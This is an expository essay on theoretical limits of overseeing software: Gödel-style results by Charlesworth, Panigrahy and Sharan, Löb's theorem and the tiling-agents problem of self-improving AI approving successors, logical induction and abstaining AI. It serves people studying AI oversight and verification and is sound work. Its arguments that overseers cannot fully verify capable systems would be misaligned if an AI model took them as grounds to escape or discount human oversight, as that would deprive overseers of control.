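Boyer raised a similar objection to Lucas in 1983, pointing out that any human mind has a finite output, which a machine could store. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas replied that what matters is what a living person could still do. One could likewise ask what proofs an overseer would give with unlimited time, but unlimited time makes mistakes more of a problem. If an overseer has an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting each proof wrong, it has about a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a million proofs, and only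 about a 0.005% chance of making none in ten million. A fallible person who continued forever would almost certainly fail the condition.

An overseer that includes a computer could do better. People could prove once that S is never wrong and have the computer produce the particular proof for each P. They would still have to get the general proof and the computer program right.

### Whether the condition is realistic

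Charlesworth lists these worries among the questions for the supplement. Section ES11 covers whether the definition of "correctly deduce" is unrealistically strong, and ES3 covers whether any examples satisfy it. According to the article, ES3 contains an example based on other researchers' practical work, and there are reasonable grounds to think it meets the theorem's condition. ES3 also discusses software that finds proofs that practical programs halt or don't halt. These proofs are informal, but Charlesworth accepts such proofs in applications of the theorem if they could in principle be made formal.

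Section ES10 is about reducing the correctness requirement, and the article reports that one could reduce it greatly. The proof of the theorem suggests why. It uses the overseer's knowledge of S only in connection with CheckMate. For the proof to work, the overseer has to get five things right:

- whether S is wrong about CheckMate
- what S prints about CheckMate, if F can prove that it prints something
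- that whatever S prints is an attempt to answer the halting problem it received
- whether CheckMate halts
- that S will not answer correctly about CheckMate

The overseer could be wrong about S on every other program and the conclusion would still follow.

Ordinary people can meet this weaker condition. The proof that the watching solver never answers about its CheckMate takes a few lines, and someone who has made thousands of mistakes elsewhere can still give it correctly.

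Charlesworth has therefore narrowed the infallibility assumption but not removed it. In the theorem as stated, the overseer must be right about one solver, but on infinitely many programs. In the weakened version, it must be right about five questions, which is hardly more than the usual requirement that a proof be correct. Lucas needed consistency across all of arithmetic. Charlesworth describes the Comprehensibility Theorem as a result for those willing to place "some limited correctness requirements on the agent", in contrast to his later COAT Theorem, which has no such requirements.

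The theorem also uses its assumption differently. Lucas and Penrose had to claim that human reasoning really is consistent or sound. Charlesworth only claims that *if* an overseer is right about S, a certain conclusion follows, so evidence of human error does not refute the theorem. It does matter to anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a particular team and a particular piece of software, because they need some reason to think that the team's proofs are correct. (In Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, trust is instead an assumption that the system is accurate.)

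The theorem is more general because it does not require the overseer to know when it is right, but this is little help to an overseer deciding whether to use the software, because it must be able to tell its own correct proofs from its mistaken ones. If F is PA with the special axioms, a computer can do this by checking each proof line by line. The theorem also allows an F that has every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. Every true statement about whether a program halts then has a one-line proof, but no program can check all such proofs, because no program can recognise all the axioms.

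## Whether an overseer can understand software as capable as itself

The Comprehensibility Theorem starts with an overseer who knows how correct a halting solver is, and ends with a halting problem that the overseer settles and the solver does not. For the oversight of very capable software, the theorem is more useful in reverse. Suppose a solver S correctly answers every halting problem that the overseer can settle with a proof. Then the overseer cannot have the knowledge of S that the theorem starts with:

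1. Suppose the overseer can correctly deduce the correctness-related properties of S, giving its proofs in the formal system F.
2. By the theorem, the overseer can then prove in F whether S's CheckMate halts. It can also prove in F that S does not answer correctly about CheckMate.
3. F is sound for arithmetic, so both results are true. The overseer has settled a halting problem that S does not answer correctly.
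4. But S answers correctly whenever the overseer can settle the problem, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 3 depends on soundness. In an unsound system, the overseer could have a valid formal proof of the wrong answer about CheckMate, as happened with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". That proof would not settle the CheckMate problem, so S could still match the overseer on every problem the overseer does settle.

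The conclusion is narrower than "the overseer doesn't understand S", because the overseer may still know a great deal about what S does with other programs. Anyone can prove that S does not answer correctly about CheckMate, but the overseer lacks a proof of whether CheckMate halts. Either it cannot prove some fact about how S handles CheckMate, or it can prove all the relevant facts but fails to combine them.

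It also doesn't follow that an overseer can understand software weaker than itself. The solver that always answers "halts" is very weak, yet no program meets Charlesworth's definition of understanding it.

### A solver that searches the overseer's own proofs

The following derivation applies one of Charlesworth's special axioms to a simple case. Charlesworth writes S′ for the formal counterpart of CheckMate. We need three more abbreviations:

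- D(S) means that whatever S prints is an attempt to answer the halting problem it received.
- C(S, S′) means that if S gives an answer about S′, the answer is correct. This is also true if S gives no answer.
- H(S′) means that S′ halts, and ¬H(S′) that it does not.

Assume that a program can list all the theorems of F and that the overseer gives proofs only in F. Let S be a version of the earlier PA-based solver that only searches proofs, here those of F, and prints "halts" or "does not halt" when it finds a proof of that answer. Assume also that F proves D(S). S will eventually find any answer the overseer could prove, so S matches the overseer.

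F is sound, so S never gives a wrong answer. Like every such solver, S gives no answer for its own S′, so S′ runs forever and C(S, S′) is true.

Now suppose that F could prove C(S, S′):

1. One of F's special axioms is D(S) → (C(S, S′) → ¬H(S′)). In words, if S is a halting solver and is not wrong about S′, then S′ runs forever.
2. F proves D(S) and C(S, S′), so two steps of "if … then" reasoning give a proof of ¬H(S′).
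3. S searches all of F's proofs, so it finds this one and prints "does not halt".
4. S′ does the opposite and halts. F has proved something false, which contradicts its soundness.

So F cannot prove C(S, S′), although it is true. F cannot prove that S is wrong about S′ either, since that is false. The overseer therefore fails the theorem's condition at S′, even though S is a short program and the overseer has all of its code. (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem has the same source, since F would in effect be confirming its own reliability.)

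Adding one axiom to F, "F is consistent", fills the gap and gives a system G. If S gave an answer about S′, F would have to prove that answer, because S prints only what F proves. But the finished run of S would be a finite record, and from this record and the special axioms F could also prove the opposite answer, so F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, S gives no answer about S′, and G can prove both C(S, S′) and ¬H(S′). An overseer who works in G can therefore settle a problem that S misses, but cannot do the same for a solver that searches the proofs of G.

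The example depends on confining the overseer to F. Charlesworth notes that if all agents had to work in one formal system like F, a single proof-searching machine would do as well as all of them combined. The theorem allows systems whose theorems no program can list, partly to avoid assuming that software can match any agent. People who trust F will usually believe it is consistent too, and nobody has written down a formal system that captures everything people would accept. The question of whether software could fully match a person, and whether that person could know it, is older than the theorem.

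### Whether a mind can know its own program

Benacerraf took it up in reply to Lucas. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of the 1967 article, considers a person and a machine W that lists theorems, and makes three assumptions:

- The person can prove that W includes basic arithmetic.
- The person can prove that they are able to prove everything W proves.
- W proves everything that follows from what the person can prove.

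Benacerraf also assumes that whatever the person can prove is true. The person can then argue that their own results are consistent, and that W is therefore consistent too, since it proves nothing beyond them. Because they know W's program, they can write the claim that W is consistent as a sentence of arithmetic. By the third assumption W proves that sentence, so W proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. But the person can prove everything W proves, so the person is inconsistent as well.

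At least one assumption must be false. Lucas rejected the third and concluded that no machine can match a mind. Benacerraf pointed out that the person could be a machine but be unable to find out which one. The argument works only if the person has W in a form that reveals its program. Someone with a sealed box that prints theorems might know that there is some true sentence it never prints, but have no way to write that sentence down.

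The argument works even if the person doesn't recognise W as themselves. If someone gives them an exact copy of their own program, labelled as somebody else's, they still cannot prove both that it includes arithmetic and that they can prove everything it proves. An overseer is in a similar position, since the software comes from outside and its code is open to inspection.

Benacerraf had doubts about the argument. An appendix shows that the principle "whatever I can prove is true" by itself leads to a contradiction, through a sentence much like the earlier one about what no human can correctly prove. Charlesworth avoids this problem by using formal proofs.

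Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that the argument was a way to refute each machine that an opponent proposes, not a direct proof. That may describe the debate fairly, but it does not rule out Benacerraf's possibility, because someone who says only that the mind is some unknown machine has not proposed a specific machine to refute.

Logicians later made the trade-off exact. William Reinhardt showed that an idealised reasoner who knows that everything it knows is true cannot also know which machine it is. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that such a reasoner can know that it is *some* machine. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a machine that knows its own code and knows only true things, but cannot know that everything it knows is true. The construction combines, for each number n, the axioms of arithmetic, some principles about knowledge, and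 a further claim that amounts to "what I know is exactly what program number n lists". A standard theorem about self-reference gives an n for which program n lists exactly the consequences of its own axioms, so the claim is true.

Alexander also describes results about several machines placed in an order. Each machine can know the exact code of every other and know that the machines below it are truthful. The machines cannot have all this knowledge if the order descends forever, at least when they also know some elementary facts about computable ordinals (which measure the length of orders that do not descend forever). This is mildly encouraging for oversight, since it shows that a machine can know both the code and the truthfulness of a machine lower in the order.

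All of these results concern proof. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, observes that a person who is a certain Turing machine cannot prove this with mathematical certainty but might have very good inductive evidence for it. An overseer can likewise have good evidence that S is reliable without the kind of proof the theorem concerns.

### Gödel's disjunction and the COAT Theorem

According to Shapiro, Gödel had made essentially this point in his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society. His main conclusion was that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about polynomial equations in whole numbers that no proof a human could conceive will settle, or both.

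Gödel imagined someone who claims to see with certainty that a definite set of axioms and rules is correct, and to believe that it contains all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent. The axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so this person knows some mathematics that the axioms do not contain, which contradicts the claim. Charlesworth points out that this argument also assumes that human reasoning is perfectly consistent. Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he never published the disjunction.

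According to *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?* (Stern 2018), if the mind is a machine, there are sentences that it can neither prove nor refute. This gives no reason to think that the mind isn't a machine. Peter Koellner showed that under one theory of truth, with plausible principles about provability, the claim that the mind is a machine can be neither proved nor refuted. Stern derives that the mind is not a machine under a different theory of truth, but that theory also proves some sentences that it classifies as not true. The derivation will not convince readers who find this unacceptable.

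Charlesworth's COAT Theorem keeps Gödel's "either … or" and drops the assumption about consistency. The name stands for "Computationalism-impossible Or 'Absolute' Truth", where an "absolute" truth is one that holds without any further hypothesis, such as 0 + 0 = 0. For any agent, at least one of the following is true:

- No software reproduces the agent's answers exactly.
- There is a specific halting problem for which the agent does not choose the true answer.

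To prove this, suppose both statements are false. Then some program reproduces the agent's answers, and the agent chooses correctly between "halts" and "does not halt" for every halting problem. So the program does too, which contradicts Turing's result. If the first statement is false, the code of the program that reproduces the agent's answers is enough to construct a halting problem that the agent fails to answer correctly, namely the program's own S′.

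Charlesworth first considers a version that asks the agent about the truth of one statement at a time. An agent that always answers "true" is a counterexample, because a program can easily imitate it and it accepts every true statement. Making the agent choose between a statement and its negation removes this counterexample.

The COAT Theorem has little content when applied to actual people. As in Boyer's objection to Lucas, a program could store a person's finite output, so the first statement is false of everyone. The second is then true simply because everyone leaves almost all halting problems unanswered. The theorem has more content for an idealised agent that could go on forever.

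Software that reproduces an overseer's answers exactly will make the same mistakes and leave the same questions unanswered, so the overseer will never find a disagreement by comparing answers.

### What counts as understanding

Benacerraf ended the main argument by saying that a person who is a machine cannot follow Socrates' advice to know oneself. Charlesworth reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the person is a machine or never errs, but needs a premise from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth wrote that a person doesn't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer by expressing it as an algorithm. Charlesworth turns this into Knuth's thesis, the claim that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it.

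The argument has two cases. If no program accurately simulates the agent, by Knuth's thesis nobody fully understands the agent, including the agent itself. If such a program exists, by the Comprehensibility Theorem the agent cannot deduce the program's correctness-related properties.

Charlesworth takes no position on whether Knuth's thesis is true. Without the thesis, the first case gives no result, and the second shows only that the agent cannot make certain deductions about halting problems. Someone might understand their own habits, motives and typical mistakes very well without making any of these deductions. Even with the thesis, the second case needs a demanding reading of "make deductions", because the theorem rules out one set of deductions and leaves many others possible.

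An overseer of software can skip the first case, because the software is already a program. But the theorem doesn't show that the overseer fails to understand the software in the everyday sense. The overseer in the proof-search example could explain every line of S and predict what it does with most ordinary programs.

### Groups, tools, randomness and hints

Charlesworth's agent can be a group of people, robots and supercomputers, as long as the group produces an official answer. Suppose some people work with a computer that helps them turn ordinary proofs into formal ones and checks long lists of cases. If this team can deduce the correctness of S, the theorem implies that S lacks the team's capability, but S may still be much better at halting problems than the people are without the computer. With good enough tools, people may therefore be able to understand software that outperforms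 them, though they could not deduce the correctness of software that matches them and their tools together.

Adding overseers doesn't always help. Ten overseers who all work in F can't settle any case that the proof-searching S misses, because S already searches every proof they could give. One overseer who also accepts that F is consistent can settle more cases than those ten together.

Randomness affects the overseer and the software differently. An agent in Charlesworth's model doesn't have to be computable, so the theorem still applies to an overseer's official answers if the overseer tosses coins.

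The software in the theorem is a deterministic Turing machine, which always does the same thing with the same input. This includes a program that takes its "random" numbers from a fixed seed, but not one that uses true randomness, because CheckMate runs its own copy of the solver, and the copy may get different random numbers. A solver that chooses between the two answers by tossing a coin will be right about its CheckMate half of the time.

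Turing's result still applies to programs that toss coins. Suppose one gave the right answer to every halting problem with probability above one half. An ordinary program could simulate it on every possible sequence of tosses, extending the sequences until one answer had a total probability above one half. That answer would always be right, so the ordinary program would solve every halting problem, which is impossible.

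Hints are a separate difficulty. In the strict version of the model, an agent receives no other input while it works on a question, because a number in another question might happen to encode the proof it is looking for. For practical use, Charlesworth allows any input that does not contain a hint or a solution. But overseers often get hints in practice. They may read a colleague's proof or ask the software for one. The natural way to apply the theorem is to count the source of the hint as part of the agent. In the proof-search example, an overseer who had never thought of assuming F's consistency could learn that S′ runs forever by reading a colleague's short proof. The colleague would then be part of the team whose capability S lacks.

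### Programs too large to debug

So far, the overseer has had unlimited time and memory. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak instead asks whether people with ordinary resources could ever check a program that captures the whole human mind.

Cherniak first estimates the size of the mind's program, roughly counting 100,000 words and concepts, 100,000 entries of general knowledge, 100,000 goals, two million personal memories and 600,000 patterns for perception and movement, or about three million items in total. As a check, Cherniak calculates that if a fifth of the synapses in the cortex stored a system of up to ten million items, each item would have about a million synapses, enough to hold roughly 60 pages of text. Estimates for the software of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the 1980s, went up to about ten million lines, and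 Cherniak estimates that the mind's program is at least a hundred times that size.

Size would matter less if the parts were independent. One can test a disk by sampling it, because a fault in one place is little evidence of a fault in another. The number of possible paths through a program grows explosively as it branches. Cherniak illustrates this growth with checking a set of beliefs for consistency by trying every combination of true and false. For fewer than 140 independent beliefs, a computer that started at the Big Bang and checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton would still not have finished. Beliefs are also interconnected, so an error in one can spread to many others.

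In 1988, proofs of correctness did not look like a solution. Cherniak cites studies that found about one bug per 100 statements even in properly tested software. The programs that David Parnas had seen proved correct were all well under 500 lines long, and a very long proof can contain mistakes. Researchers have since verified much larger programs, which weakens this part of the argument.

Another part of Cherniak's argument has held up better. Cherniak expects a mind to rely on quick methods that are sometimes wrong, because exact ones would take too long. The checker then has to decide which errors are acceptable, and on which inputs, rather than require the program to be always correct. That decision depends on what people want from the program and which situations it will encounter, and neither is easy to specify.

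Cherniak says that this is not a proof of impossibility, and leaves open that a program with a simpler structure than the mind's might be just as intelligent. Better tools or a tidier design could overcome the obstacles Cherniak describes, but they would not help an overseer who works only in F. That overseer already has a short, tidy solver and needs a new axiom instead.

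## Trusting a system to be accurate instead of proving it

An overseer who works only in F can add one axiom and then beat the solver that searches F's proofs. People often add such an axiom without noticing. They test a system for a while, or read someone else's analysis of it, and then assume its answers are right. Panigrahy and Sharan, whose 2025 paper came out at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), prove that if a system is accurate and people trust it to be accurate, it cannot match human reasoning on every problem.

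### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

In their setting, a system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains, for example by printing "don't know". It may toss coins along the way. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. If the system tosses coins, even a tiny probability of a wrong answer makes it inaccurate.
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. Their reason may be a proof, a long record of successful tests or a mistaken theory.
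- A system is a human-level reasoner if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system solves that problem with some probability above zero.

Accuracy is much the same as partial correctness, so a system that always prints "don't know" is accurate. Trust is a fact about the users rather than the system, so they may trust an inaccurate system or distrust an accurate one. A system lacks human-level reasoning if it misses a single problem that some human can solve, even if it solves millions that no human can. According to the theorem, no system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once.

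### Gödel_program

The main example concerns programs that halt on every input, which Panigrahy and Sharan call "well-behaved". Let A be the system. In the simplest case, A is deterministic and always finishes, and the problem it cannot solve is this program:

```
Gödel_program:
    if A(Gödel_program) is "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A answered "well-behaved", Gödel_program would loop and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore prints something else, and the program stops. This gives anyone who trusts A a short proof that Gödel_program is well-behaved, although A can never give that answer.

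Trust hardly matters in this simple case, because it only saves a person the wait while A runs. A always finishes, so they can run it on Gödel_program, see "don't know", and conclude that the program stops.

The full version also covers systems that may run forever or toss coins. Here Gödel_program doesn't run A. It takes two inputs, a program P and a text T, where T is supposed to be a step-by-step record of A examining P. It does the following:

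1. It checks whether T is a valid record of A examining P. If not, it stops.
2. If the record does not end with the answer "well-behaved", it stops.
3. If the record does end with that answer, it runs P on the pair (P, T), provided P accepts such inputs, and returns P's output with the word "Not" in front.

If A is accurate, Gödel_program halts on every input. The checks always finish because T is a finite text. Gödel_program runs P only when A has answered that P is well-behaved, and in that case P halts.

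Now suppose that some run of A ended with the answer that Gödel_program is well-behaved. Give Gödel_program its own text and the record of that run. In step 3 it runs itself on the same two inputs, so its output would have to be that same output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. What would actually happen is that the program would keep calling itself and never stop, so A's answer would be false. An accurate A never gives it. (Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step for any A, but an inaccurate A could give the answer and be wrong. The theorem assumes accuracy, so it still holds.)

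Nobody can settle this version by waiting, because the program has infinitely many possible inputs, so people need to trust A or know something equivalent. The records also deal with randomness, which the Comprehensibility Theorem leaves out. Even if A gave the answer in only one run out of a billion, the record of that run could serve as T.

### Plans, graphs and harmful programs

Another of their programs is effectively CheckMate. People who trust A can prove that this program runs forever, but A cannot give that answer if it is accurate.

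Panigrahy and Sharan turn this program into a planning problem. A planner is given a starting state, a goal and a set of moves, and must find moves that reach the goal or show that none do. The states are the program's states, each move is one step of its run, and the goal is for it to halt. There is a short proof that the goal can't be reached, but A prints "don't know". This planning problem is unusual because the program is deterministic, so the planner never has a choice of moves.

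The version for graphs is finite. The question is whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. The network may be enormous, but a short program describes it. The underlying program runs A to check whether the program itself will still be running after N steps, and stops as soon as A outputs "yes". If A output "yes" well before step N, the program would stop too early and the answer would be false. An accurate A must therefore spend nearly N steps on the question or print "don't know". People who trust A need only a few lines of proof, whether N is a thousand or a trillion.

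This is a reply to the objection that real computers are finite and so have no true halting problems. But it shows only that A is slow, because A can simulate the program and answer correctly if it has more than N steps available.

The same pattern holds for the behavioural properties in Rice's theorem. Suppose A checks whether programs ever enter certain harmful states. We can write a program that runs A on the program's own code, does something harmful if A outputs "harmless", and does nothing harmful otherwise. If A is accurate, it will not output "harmless", so the program is harmless. This assumes that A always finishes and that running A is itself harmless. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that programs might really call a general-purpose system in this way. But if A is deterministic, people can again run it and see what it prints, so they don't need to trust that it is accurate.

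### Probabilities instead of certain answers

Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a looser requirement, which they call calibration. If A prints "halts" about a program with probability p above zero, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to "does not halt".

The program that defeats such a system runs A on the program's own text many times. It uses a statistical test, with a 1% chance of error, to check whether A prints "halts" more than half the time. If so, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops.

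| How often A prints "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Within 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| more than half of the time | at most 1% | no |
| exactly half of the time | at most 10% | no |
| sometimes, but less than half of the time | at least 99% | no |
| never | at least 99% | no requirement |

If A is calibrated, it therefore never prints "halts", although people who trust it to be calibrated can prove that the program halts with a probability of at least 99%. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains, but their definition still allows A to print "does not halt" in up to about a quarter of its runs.

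This requirement applies to each program separately, which makes it much stricter than ordinary calibration, which is about averages. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. But a deterministic program halts with probability 0 or 1, so a system that printed "halts" half of the time about the Goldbach program would violate the requirement whether or not the conjecture is true. The theorem does not show that a system calibrated in the ordinary sense must fall short of humans.

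### Comparison with the Comprehensibility Theorem

Both theorems use the statement that if the system is not wrong about its own CheckMate, then CheckMate runs forever. Anyone can prove this statement, but to conclude that CheckMate runs forever, a human also needs the premise that the system is not wrong about it. The theorems differ in how the human gets that premise.

| | Charlesworth | Panigrahy and Sharan |
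|---|---|---|
| The system's errors | allowed, even infinitely many | none allowed |
| Coin tosses by the system | not allowed | allowed |
| What the human needs | formal proofs about the system's correctness | the assumption that the system is accurate |
| How the human reasons | in a specified sound formal system | by ordinary informal proof |

Panigrahy and Sharan don't require users to do the analysis that Charlesworth requires, but their theorem covers only systems that never make a mistake. This excludes the solver that always answers "halts". They also distinguish their result from the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, because they don't claim that humans can outdo every machine.

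### Greater ability or an extra premise

The human's proof starts from the premise that A is accurate, which A may not have. A's designers could add this premise as an axiom, creating a new system A′ that can solve A's Gödel_program. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly reply that A′ has a Gödel_program of its own. But another machine could solve that one too if its designers built in the assumption that A′ is accurate, and this machine would not have to be clever. So the theorem separates a system from any human or machine outside it that assumes its accuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior.

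The words "provably correct" in the definition of human-level reasoning also raise a difficulty. A proof from an unproved assumption only establishes an "if … then" statement. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true and someone assumes it. They can then "prove" in one line that a program that searches for a counterexample never halts, but they haven't solved the problem, and nobody would blame a system for abstaining on it.

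Trust in a system is less arbitrary than this. People who act on every answer without checking it already rely on the system being accurate, so they have little reason to object to using its accuracy as a premise. If they have also proved that the system is accurate, they have solved a problem that it can't, much like Charlesworth's overseer. Seeing it give a million correct answers would give them good evidence that Gödel_program is well-behaved, but not a proof.

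Trust can also be misplaced. Someone who trusts the earlier solver with the 1,000-step limit can conclude, by the reasoning above, that its CheckMate runs forever. The solver also answers "does not halt", but CheckMate then stops, so both the person and the solver are wrong.

This person could have discovered the mistake by looking at the solver's answer, because any definite answer that a solver gives about its own CheckMate shows that the solver is inaccurate. The lack of an answer is weak evidence of accuracy, since the designers of an inaccurate solver can make it detect its own CheckMate and abstain.

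Under the theorem, a system can match human reasoning only if it is inaccurate, or if it is accurate but nobody assumes so. The solver that searches F's proofs is accurate, but people who reason only in F do not assume that it is.

### Löb's theorem

So far, people have assumed that a system other than themselves is accurate. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states the theorem in terms of trust. One formal system trusts another about a statement φ if the first proves that φ is true whenever the second proves φ. By Löb's theorem, a system can trust itself in this sense only about statements it already proves.

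The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add the axiom "φ is false" to F. The enlarged system proves that F does not prove φ.
3. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, F would prove φ. So the enlarged system can go on to prove its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent, which means that F proves φ.

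Adding an axiom that amounts to "everything this system proves is true", where "this system" includes the new axiom, would not get around this. For every statement, the system would then prove that if the statement is provable in the system, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

Two formal systems cannot fully trust each other either. Suppose F₁ and F₂ each trust the other about everything. If F₁ proves φ, then F₂ can verify that proof and, because it trusts F₁, also proves φ. F₁ can establish all of this, and it trusts F₂, so it proves "if F₁ proves φ, then φ is true" for every φ. F₁ therefore proves everything. This kind of trust can only go one way, as it does when Panigrahy and Sharan's users trust their system.

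The problem also arises for an agent's beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from three common assumptions: the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a simple "if … then" step, it believes that it holds each of its beliefs, and it believes everything its logic proves. If the agent can also form sentences about its own beliefs, several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

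### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 what Löb's theorem means for software that improves itself. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in F that the action serves its goal. It might achieve more by building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. This is usually called "tiling". *LessWrong's tiling agents* explains that an agent tiles if it builds a similar or better version of itself, which builds another, and so on in a repeating pattern.

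The agent can't examine each of the successor's actions beforehand, because a more capable successor will find actions that the agent has not thought of. It has to approve them all with a general statement: whenever the successor proves in F that an action serves the goal, the action does serve it. By Löb's theorem, F proves this about a particular action only if F already proves that the action serves the goal. The Löbian obstacle is that the agent can therefore approve the successor only if it can already prove all of the successor's results itself, including any false ones.

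An agent that reasons in a stronger system, F plus the axiom "F is sound", can approve a successor that reasons in F. But that successor can only approve agents that reason in something weaker than F. Each generation would have to give up some of its predecessor's axioms, and an agent that is supposed to improve itself can't keep doing this for long.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) continued to work on the problem. *MIRI's New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on "Vingean reflection", which is reasoning about future versions of oneself that may be far more intelligent.

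*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes that the successor should be allowed to think but not to act. The original agent then only has to accept particular conclusions as they arrive, rather than affirm in advance that every future conclusion will be correct. The paper justifies accepting them by using "assertibility", a weaker notion than truth. For an agent that rewrites its own code, the restriction could put some parts of the code off limits. Barring the successor from acting also gives up part of the reason for building it, which was to let it act on what it finds.

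*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers reasoning that, unlike a proof, can be revised later. ZFC (the set theory ZF plus the axiom of choice) illustrates the difference. It proves that for any finite set of its own axioms, there is a ZFC proof of their consistency. But it can't get from "there is a proof that these axioms are consistent" to "these axioms are consistent" for all finite sets at once. If it could, it would prove its own consistency, because a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. A reasoner that makes estimates could take this step provisionally, and withdraw it if a contradiction turned up. The paper describes it as plausible that such a reasoner could trust itself, but does not prove it.

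### Probabilities in place of proof

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proves a form of self-trust for a reasoner that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language. The reasoner revises these probabilities daily, while a slow process supplies it with proved theorems.

The probabilities work like prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a probability of 50% means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, suppose the reasoner kept giving a 30% probability to claims that a particular far-off digit of π is a 7. A trader could keep selling these shares and profit without limit, so a logical inductor's price has to settle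 near 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a reasoner. For any one trader, one can find prices at which it would not trade. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single one, and each day it sets prices at which that combined trader would not trade.

A logical inductor learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones. Roughly, its present probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability being above 90%, is about 90% or more. This leads to no contradiction because the inductor never has to treat its later probability as a proof. It can even handle a sentence such as "today's probability of this sentence is below 50%". The probability settles so close to 50% that no efficient trader can profit from knowing which side it is on.

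This guarantee is much weaker than the approval that an agent wanted to give its successor. It covers only the reasoner's own later probabilities, which come from the same algorithm with more time. It doesn't cover actions, or a successor with different code. It also holds only in the long run, so a logical inductor may be badly wrong about its first billion questions. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and cannot choose which questions to work on.

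A logical inductor can't, in general, become nearly certain that a program never halts by observing more and more of its steps, because it never becomes certain of anything that has no proof. If its source of theorems is PA, its probability that the search for a contradiction in PA runs forever stays below some number less than 1, no matter how many steps it observes. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted this kind of learning from examples, but they cite a 2013 result by Sawin and Demski that no computable method can combine it with the other properties they wanted.

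### Checking answers and saying "I don't know"

A system whose answers must be definite can't express doubt as a probability, but it can abstain. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that such a system must sometimes abstain, even on problems that some other program solves without error.

One of their examples is about chemotherapy. A patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, in the shortest possible time. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the best plan is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the second rate stays at 1/2 and the first varies, the best plan depends on which rate is higher. When both are 1/2, every way of dividing the time between the treatments is equally good.

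The same number can appear in a question as "1/2" or as a program that computes it to any precision. If the program has produced 0.5 followed by more than a million zeros, the number may be exactly 1/2 or slightly different.

Suppose first that each problem has only one description. Then a program can answer every question correctly. It stores the one description in which the rates are equal and a correct answer for it. For every other description, it computes digits until the rates differ.

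Suppose instead that the program must accept every description and always give an answer. A simplified version of the argument uses the program's own code to write a description that it answers wrongly. The description produces the digits of 1/2 until the program recommends a plan, then produces digits that make the other plan better. Bastounis and colleagues prove that any such program is wrong infinitely often. They call this the Consistent Reasoning Paradox. "Consistent reasoning" is their term for correctly answering a problem however it is worded, which they consider necessary for human-level AI.

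The question an AI fails on can be about as long as the AI's own program. In the programming language MATLAB, it needs at most 3,300 characters more than the program. For a large system, nobody would type such a long question by accident. But Bastounis and colleagues note that the question only has to include the code that handles basic arithmetic, and that shorter questions may also cause errors.

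They also claim that checking the AI's answers is strictly harder than solving the problems, although in ordinary experience checking is usually easier. Suppose the AI recommends the first treatment and a completely reliable source recommends the second. If the rates are equal, both are right. If the second rate is even slightly higher, the AI is wrong. A checker that knows one correct answer still can't tell whether the other is also correct without determining whether the two rates are exactly equal. For the same reason, an AI may give a correct answer that no AI can prove correct.

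Tossing coins does not help the checker. If a coin-tossing checker were right with probability above one half on every question in some collection, we could turn it into a deterministic checker that is always right on that collection, by the same argument as for coin-tossing halting solvers. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI can't be "almost sure" that it is correct, because it can either establish this with certainty or do no better than a coin flip.

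This overstates what the theorem means for everyday use. The probability in the theorem comes from the checker's coin tosses on each question, including questions designed to defeat it. A checker could fail on those and still be right about 99.9% of the questions people actually ask, so users could reasonably be almost sure of its verdicts.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that an AI that is allowed to abstain can accept every description of these problems, never give a wrong answer and explain the answers it gives. It takes a question and a time limit. When the time is up, it prints either "I know" with an answer and a proof, or "I don't know". Given enough time, it solves every problem that has a single correct answer. When the rates are equal, it prints "I don't know" whatever the time limit.

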